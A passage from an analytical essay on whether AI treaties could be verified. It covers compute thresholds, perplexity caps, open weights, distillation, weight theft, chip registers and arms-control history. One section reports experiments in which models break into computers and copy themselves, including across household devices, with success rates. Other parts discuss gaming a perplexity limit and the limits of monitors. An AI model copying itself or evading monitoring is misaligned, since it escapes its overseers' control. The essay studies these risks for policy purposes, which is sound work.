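| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | 4 or 5 |

Within a year, a treaty that banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer block this ability. After three years, the run would fall below the European threshold too. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that compute per dollar also improves about 1.5 times a year. Combined with the drop in compute needed, this would cut the cost of the run by a factor of 4.5 each year. If the run cost $100 million at the start, it would cost about $54,000 after five years. Centrifuges also made enrichment cheaper, but they did not reduce the amount of uranium that a bomb needs.

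Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in 2023 that cheaper training has two consequences, which they named the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect, shown in the table, is that more and more actors can afford a given ability. The performance effect is that the richest developers can build more capable models by spending as much as before. They therefore usually reach a new ability first and keep a lead even while the old ones spread.

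Wider access is the problem for any agreement meant to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands. A ban on large training runs fails once small runs are enough to produce that ability. A cap on chips fails too, because it is far easier to secretly assemble 119 chips than 28,900. Wider access also weakens a ban on releasing weights, because outsiders who cannot download a model may be able to train an equivalent.

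The performance effect is a greater threat to an agreement meant to hold two rivals at roughly their present level. At the same illustrative rate, after five years under a fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, each side could train a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start, and every inspection would find it in compliance. If one side's methods improved faster, it would pull ahead without exceeding the limit, and counting chips would not reveal its lead.

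The performance effect is reassuring in one way, though. If the leaders reach each dangerous ability some years before anyone else, inspectors can concentrate on a few large sites for the first warning, and governments have time to prepare defences. How much time depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, and published estimates of that rate differ too widely to say.

### Training that the usual count leaves out

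Compute thresholds date from a time when nearly all compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assumed this was still true, just as companies were moving to other methods. He cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The slowdown proved temporary, but companies have kept using the other methods.

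The main one is reinforcement learning. The developer gives a pretrained model problems with checkable answers, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts the weights so that successful lines of reasoning become more likely. If the model from the earlier example, with 200 billion weights and a pretraining run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, makes 100 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, writing them takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on all of them takes another 6 × 10²⁴. Together, that adds 13 per cent to the compute used in pretraining. These numbers are invented, but the actual gains can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

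OpenAI's history also supports this. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that the company's models barely improved in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all the progress came from reasoning and later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

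Lawmakers can easily write rules that count compute used outside pretraining. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in a model's total, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI explicitly includes reinforcement learning. But counting these operations together doesn't make them equivalent. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for pretraining, or much less if the model has already learned what it can from the training problems.

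Inference is harder to include in a compute threshold. When a model gains ability by thinking for longer, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer, the extra compute is not part of any training run. Barnett hopes that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, they will need large clusters that inspectors already watch. That may be true, but the amounts of compute can be small. Ten thousand attempts by the example model, each a million tokens long, take 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

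Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the total compute that a company spends on improving its models' abilities, rather than the compute used in a single run. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss real capability work. The simplest definition would count everything the company does, but they reject it mainly because it would leave no room for safety research. A limit on the total is harder to evade than a threshold per run, since splitting or relabelling the work gains nothing. It still measures compute, though, so it becomes less effective at the same rate as methods improve.

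### Perplexity as a yardstick

If a FLOP keeps changing in value, an agreement could try to measure the model itself. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester goes through the text and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

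log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the true next token)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Testers normally measure the score after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, and engineers often call it pretraining loss.

A perplexity limit is attractive for a treaty because better pretraining methods do not weaken it. If a developer learns to achieve the same perplexity with a third of the compute, the limit still applies at that perplexity. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

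Pachocki published scores for 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's own collection. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test set was small. Larger runs also lower the score, so the speed-up isn't an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, but it does suggest that rates taken from the years before 2024 may be too low for 2026.

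Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people are better able to understand and monitor what models do. He expects new "transformative capabilities" as scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he does not know what those capabilities will be (quoted in David Manheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Panda's objection therefore applies to perplexity as well as compute, because developers can measure perplexity very precisely and still have no theory of which score is dangerous.

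Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, sets out these drawbacks with his figures.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, which scores 22 points higher at about the same loss.

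Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could adjust its training to worsen the score without making the model worse, with almost no downside. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

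Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough measurement of how much the first objection matters. It compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ability rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, against 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same pattern held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the pattern would hold, and companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict. Half speed would still be a substantial slowdown, but as a fixed threshold for dangerous ability, perplexity fails for the same reason as compute, though more slowly.

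Comparing companies raises a smaller problem. Manheim points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to guess, so Anthropic's models look closer to any per-token limit than they are. Scoring per character or per word removes most of this distortion, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

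They worry more about gaming. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but might still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes of method. They also expect companies under a cap to keep finding better training methods without using them. If someone then broke the cap or stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the cap. They still favour the proposal, arguing that a flawed standard can be amended.

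A limit on perplexity would also be hard to verify, a weakness that critics of the proposal have mostly overlooked because they are thinking of companies that publish what they build. Inspectors can measure a model's perplexity only if someone gives them the model in its raw state, and only on text that the developer has not secretly trained on, so they cannot test a hidden model. The limit would therefore still need the chip register and the workload checks, and would replace only the threshold at which the rule applies.

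### Can governments keep lowering the threshold?

The obvious reply to this argument is that the parties to an agreement can change the threshold. Barnett's plan for restraining AI assumes they will, and the European Commission already has the power to change its own threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the parties could divide the limit by three each year.

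That would work until the limit reaches equipment that ordinary organisations own. The next table shows how many years pass before a given machine could produce an ability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP in one year of continuous running. It uses the same example chip and assumes that a good gaming card runs at an eighth of that chip's speed.

| Machine running for a year | Needs fall 2× a year | 3× | 6× | 60× |
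|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight AI chips | 10 years | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| One AI chip | 13 years | 8.2 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| One gaming card | 16 years | 10 | 6.2 | 2.7 |

Verification becomes difficult well before the last row. At 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the level reached after five years at the threefold rate, a laboratory with 33 chips could break the limit in a year. That limit is slightly more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Many universities and medium-sized companies could break it, and nearly all of them would have lawful reasons to own the chips. A year or so later, a single eight-chip server could do so, and companies buy these as standard products to run their own software. Inspectors would then have the same problem as UNSCOM's biologists, whose list included breweries and vaccine plants because they used the same tanks as a weapons program.

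The register would also have to be more complete. To rule out a secret 100-day run at the five-year level in a country with two million chips, inspectors would have to account for all but 119 (0.006 per cent) of them.

Barnett accepts that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He proposes restricting research into more efficient methods as well, but verifying that is very different from verifying limits on compute.

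The table may be too pessimistic. One card must also hold the model in its memory, and a large model won't fit, so some researchers would limit the memory of unmonitored machines. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that large runs gain most from new methods, the compute needed may fall more slowly as it approaches what a single machine can supply. However, their slowest rate is for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred thousand times smaller than anything in the table. They also argue that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods, because some improvements look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. A treaty that capped large runs early might therefore keep its threshold effective for longer.

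On the other hand, the table holds chip speed constant, and chips will get faster. It also assumes that everyone knows how quickly training methods are improving. To lower the limit by the right amount, the parties would have to know how efficient the best current methods are, and companies guard those methods closely. A developer that privately found a tenfold improvement could train under the old limit until somebody else found it too, and its chip records would look normal.

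## Does a finished model spread like a living organism?

Compute thresholds and chip registers apply when a developer trains a model. Copying the finished model takes no further training, so from then on AI looks much more like biology.

A thief with one vial of a pathogen can grow as much as his tanks can hold, just as a thief with one file of model weights can copy it as often as he likes. The owner still has the original, so an inventory check would find nothing missing, and nobody can recall the copies. The amount someone holds also hardly matters, because a thousand stored copies are no more dangerous than one.

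Copying is almost free. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, sending it takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person every 2.2 hours, there would be a billion copies in under three days. Bacteria in a tank multiply faster until they run out of food, and copying would similarly stop when there were no drives left to store the files.

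### Open-weight models

Most copying of capable models is legal and deliberate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can get around a model's built-in safeguards once its developer has released the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions on the model-sharing website Hugging Face that people have altered to remove every safeguard.

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

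The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where the model came from. The committees compared this with telecoms equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, which engineers could find more easily than a renamed model.

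The committees want America to build its own open models and restrict Chinese ones, so they had a reason to make the problem sound large. But they had trouble tracing the models even though they can demand documents from companies in America, which most foreign inspectors could not do.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones determines how long only a few developers control a dangerous ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured this lag for hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier.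 On the simulated attacks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI had fewer of these tests and gives them less weight. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

GLM-5.2 had not caught up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at developing attacks on software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Yet the House Homeland Security Committee cites a September finding by an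 American developer that the newest model from GLM's maker, Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model that is only a few months behind can still score far lower just after a big jump.

A lag of about half a year would matter a great deal to a treaty that capped training. If the leading companies stopped at the cap, open-weight developers might reach it some months later and publish their models, giving everyone whatever abilities the cap allowed. After publishing the weights, a developer could not cut off an attacker the way a company that runs its own model can by closing the attacker's account.

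### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Companies commonly do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a developer can also use it to copy a rival's abilities without permission. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from leading American models.

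Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all. At $15 per million tokens, they cost $150,000. By the usual formula, training a model with 200 billion weights on them takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

That is one five-thousandth of the pretraining run in the earlier example. The price and quantities are invented, but a run that small would not look unusual to inspectors, and a compute threshold would not count the compute the rival had used to train the original.

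Distilling a model produces a poorer copy than copying its file. The developer needs a strong model to start with, and that model learns only what the collected answers demonstrate. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on software attacks. American companies try to stop their models from helping with such attacks, so there were presumably fewer good answers to collect.

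The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. If that is right, a halt by the leading companies would slow their followers too, so the lag measured during a race would be a poor guide to what happens under a treaty. The companies can also resist this copying in a way that the owner of a stolen file cannot, because every harvested answer passes through their servers.

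### Theft, papers and people

Someone who steals the weights gets a perfect copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Little is publicly known about theft by governments, but that would be true even if such thefts were common, because copying a file need not disturb the original.

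The size of the file offers some protection. If a company limits the traffic leaving its data centre to 10 megabits per second, sending out a terabyte takes nine days instead of two hours, which gives its security staff longer to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind. They would not stop an insider who could plug in a portable drive. Pathogens lack this protection because a thief needs only a few cells.

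Methods can spread without anyone transferring a file. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and by 2023 all eight authors had left Google, several of them to found AI companies. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and a paper explaining how it was trained. Some know-how is taken illegally. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms.

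Nuclear know-how also leaked, but the recipients still had to produce the fissile material, which was slow. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb four years later, after a new reactor had made the plutonium. Libya bought warhead drawings from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, then gave them up in 2004 without having made any highly enriched uranium.

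Someone who steals a model's weights can start using the model the same day, without having to train it. Training a trillion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens would occupy 17,400 of the example chips for 100 days. Stolen weights do lose value quickly, though. A bomb built to Fuchs's description would still destroy a city today, but models that anyone can download for free now outperform the best secret model of 2023.

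Public release can spread a model further than theft, and Panda and Chris LaRoche argued that it has no nuclear counterpart. The closest may be the Smyth Report, the American government's account of how it built the bomb, published three days after the attack on Nagasaki. Its readers learned a good deal of physics but would still have needed plutonium to build a bomb, whereas people who download an open-weight model receive the capability itself.

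Gibbons compares the company heads who decide on such releases with American presidents, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A launch kills immediately, but harm from a released model comes later, when someone misuses it. *Beyond the Binary* reviewed policy in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model. A treaty on release would have to set one before anyone could check compliance.

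### What a copy needs in order to run

A bacterium contains everything it needs to turn sugar and salts into another bacterium, including the machinery that reads its genes. A file of weights has no such machinery, so it does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), researchers built a closer imitation of biological reproduction. Given a fixed prompt, a small model writes a text that the researchers call its genome. The text is a program that defines and trains a new model, and the new model trains on that same text, so it learns to write it too. Like genes, the text is a set of instructions for producing the offspring. It describes how to learn the offspring's weights rather than listing them. The researchers still supply the computer that runs the program.

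To run a large model at a useful speed, all its weights have to sit in the chips' own fast memory. If each chip has 80 gigabytes, the trillion-weight model needs

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5, so 13 chips

and 13,000 chips hold at most 1,000 full copies. The true number would be lower, because each conversation takes up memory too. Chips with more memory change the figure without changing the principle. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so eight would be enough for one copy.

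The number of chips also limits how much work the copies can do. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 13,000 chips perform 5.2 × 10¹⁸. At two operations per weight for each token, together they can write

5.2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 2.6 million tokens per second

That is enough for 52,000 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which could raise the number several times, but their owners would still need more chips to do more work.

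Large-scale use can therefore be counted. A government that stole the model and wanted it to do the work of tens of thousands of programmers would need almost as many chips as the original training run, and stockpiling extra copies of the file would not help. In a country with two million chips, 13,000 is 0.65 per cent, and a good register might show that they were missing.

A single copy, however, can run on thirteen chips, which fit in two ordinary servers, and a register is unlikely to be accurate enough to show that so few are missing. The value of counting chips therefore depends on whether the harm requires scale. Automating a country's AI research does, but planning one break-in to a power company's network or advising one person who wants to make a poison may not. The comparison with biology works well for harms that don't require scale.

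A register also would not show that a declared data centre had swapped a permitted model for a stolen one, which takes minutes. If inspectors could trust the chips' logs, the fingerprints Shavit proposed might reveal the swap, because the stolen file would not match any permitted training run.

### Smaller models

Smaller models take less time to copy and need fewer chips to run. This table assumes one byte per weight, a connection of one gigabit per second and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip. It leaves out the memory that conversations use.

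| Weights in the model | File size | Time to send | Most copies on 13,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 1,000 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 6,500 |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 26,000 |
| 9 billion | 9 GB | 72 seconds | 104,000 |

Engineers can also store each weight in half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. The 27-billion-weight model then takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. People own many millions of these cards, and nobody keeps a register of them. Their slow connections make them unsuitable for large training runs but matter little for running separate copies of a small model, which hardly need to exchange data. At an eighth of the example chip's speed, a million gaming cards could do as much of this work as 125,000 AI chips.

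Small models are weaker than the best large models of their time, so an agreement that covered only the most capable models could ignore gaming cards for a while. How long depends on algorithmic efficiency, because better methods, including distillation, also let developers fit a given ability into fewer weights. Once a model with a dangerous ability fits on a gaming card, even large-scale use could happen on hardware that inspectors can't practically count.

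### Can a model copy itself?

So far, people have done the copying. Several groups have tested whether a model could copy itself without help, as a germ does.

AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench, which divides replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute, and keeping the copy running. The tests include passing an identity check for a financial service and buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent.

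The models did best at the early steps, such as getting money and compute, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI used simplified versions of the tasks, and a model loose on the internet would have to complete all of them in sequence undetected. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

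Later tests combined the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues gave models a network of vulnerable computers and tested whether the models could break into one and start a working copy there. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 6 per cent for the older Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent and the older GPT-5 in none.

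The latest closed models were copying the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, rather than their own, which their developers keep secret. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights. Qwen models could skip that step, and one with 27 billion weights, running on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts, compared with 6 to 19 per cent for an earlier Qwen model with 122 billion weights. A successful copy could go on to attack the next computer. At a success rate of one in three, each copy would need about three targets to produce another, and each target would have to be both open to attack and equipped with a large enough chip.

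Anthropic's researchers then asked whether the large chip was necessary. Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. They expected such a replicator to be slow, doubling in days, and hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off.

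The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises the researchers' three main experiments. In the first, a model with 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In the second, the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second. In the third, they gave models a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole copying cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

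Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no hacking or self-replication and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. The imitation devices did have an open port with no password, and they were too small to hold GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged both limits and called their result an upper bound on real-world success. They expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past progress continued, but described that as a rough estimate. Kurtzer is right that nobody has yet seen a model run and copy itself on household devices. Air and colleagues' results are better evidence of self-replication because their models broke into other computers and started copies there, although a register of AI chips would cover the hardware they used.

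No register will ever cover television boxes, but their low computing power limits how much they matter. A group of 15 running the 26-billion-weight model produces 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. Google said in 2025 that a single criminal network had infected more than ten million Android devices, mostly cheap ones of this kind. If all ten million ran the model in such groups, they would produce about 260,000 tokens per second in total. At the speeds assumed earlier, 34 AI chips could do the same. Removing every infected box could take years, but a few servers would be far better for an operator with large workloads.

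## How much of the difficulty is political rather than physical?

Some obstacles to verifying an AI agreement would remain even if every government opened every building to inspectors. A copied model would still fit on a portable drive, and better training methods would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability. Other obstacles exist mainly because governments keep inspectors out. Inspectors who could enter any building in a country, count its chips and question its engineers would probably find a large secret data centre, but no government has offered them that kind of access.

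### What else an inspector sees

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, when such agreements could often produce the same balance of power more cheaply. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect its forces.

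Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more access than a state can safely give, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

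Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. If future gains count as much as present ones, a state will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides, and so the most one side can offer the other for complying. G is what the cheating side gains by succeeding rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

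Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least 44 per cent of attempts if success is worth 60, and at least 89 per cent if success is worth 100. An agreement therefore needs much closer monitoring if it covers something that could overturn the balance of power, as many people expect advanced AI could.

Yet in the model, high stakes alone never prevent a deal. If monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always agree on enough of it, however tempting it was to cheat. Real governments bargain less freely than the model's states, but the result suggests that the other secrets an inspector might learn are a bigger obstacle than the stakes.

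The authors' starkest example of political difficulty is Iraq, which kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections after it had ended its weapons programmes. They argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers no longer needed Iraq's permission, and they established that the weapons were gone.

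States have sometimes avoided the problem by limiting only what they could see from outside. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers capped the number and size of their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

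In the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides eventually settled for less access. American engineers designed a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

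### Silos, fermenters and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe score weapons technologies on two measures to find which make this problem worst.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who come to check one thing also learn about many others, so access does more damage.

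The scores can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and long-range missiles. The United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964 but wanted inspectors at both military and civilian launch facilities, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

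| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Few uses | Limits, with varied verification |
| Production of fissile material | No | Few uses | Intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | No | Few military uses, many civilian | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Few military uses, many civilian | A ban without inspections |

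The nuclear case matters most for the comparison with AI. Plutonium is easy to measure, and states let inspectors measure it because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces or economy. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but the worry was limited to secrets about nuclear technology.

Chemicals and modern biotechnology have the same scores, yet Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in a "dead zone", where they expect agreements to fail, and chemicals among the technologies that states can inspect. The commercial and political disputes that blocked the biological protocol in 2001 probably explain much of the difference.

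Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone too. They expect it to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, and to spread so widely that access to one system would expose many others. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. But they were writing about what AI does, and their data set leaves out the means of production and components such as microprocessors, so they never scored chips or data centres.

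A data centre would do badly on both measures if an agreement banned certain uses of AI. A cluster that trains a military model looks the same as one that trains a chatbot, and its owner can switch between the two uses in minutes. An agreement that limited the amount of compute would be easier to check, because inspectors would need to know how much calculation the chips did but not what the model was for. But the same buildings may still hold a company's most valuable trade secrets, its customers' data and work for intelligence agencies. On secrecy, AI is much worse placed than nuclear power.

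### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley starts from this mixed position and argues that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. In his example, the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, which is less demanding than a cap. Each side could keep developing AI and would get only a warning of what the other was doing. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn the other side.

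Even this modest arrangement would reveal a lot about the monitored country. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what passes between them. It could use the answers to work out how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data. The country also has to consider that better analysis, including by future AI systems, could extract more from the reports it hands over today.

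Fears of espionage and of cheating can reinforce each other. The monitored country restricts its data to guard against espionage, which leaves the other side unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement on that side use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets. A more capable monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Hourly reports of chip activity at a site would disclose 8,760 figures a year, from which an analyst could probably tell when runs started, crashed and finished. A monthly report on whether any run exceeded the limit would disclose only 12 yes-or-no answers a year. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory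 was a filter of this kind.

Nobody has shown that a filter would work for AI. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls its use against a hostile state "conjecture". A missile sensor checks a large object passing through a gate, whereas a compute monitor has to sum up months of activity on thousands of chips. The monitoring country must also believe that nobody has rigged the filter to hide violations, which is harder to confirm the more the filter conceals. A filter also doesn't limit what countries can learn from spies and satellites.

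There is still a strong case for trying to build a good filter, because it would help with the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. It would also help companies that want to prove something to a regulator without revealing their methods to competitors.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments would still have to decide how much checking is enough even if their instruments were perfect. In 1958 Soviet and Western scientists agreed on a system to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, according to a history published by the Hoover Institution. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The American and Soviet governments then argued for years about how many visits to allow.

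Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960, and that the Soviet Union offered three, then withdrew the offer in 1961. At the end of 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten, in an informal conversation without an interpreter. In February 1963, the United States lowered its proposal to seven.

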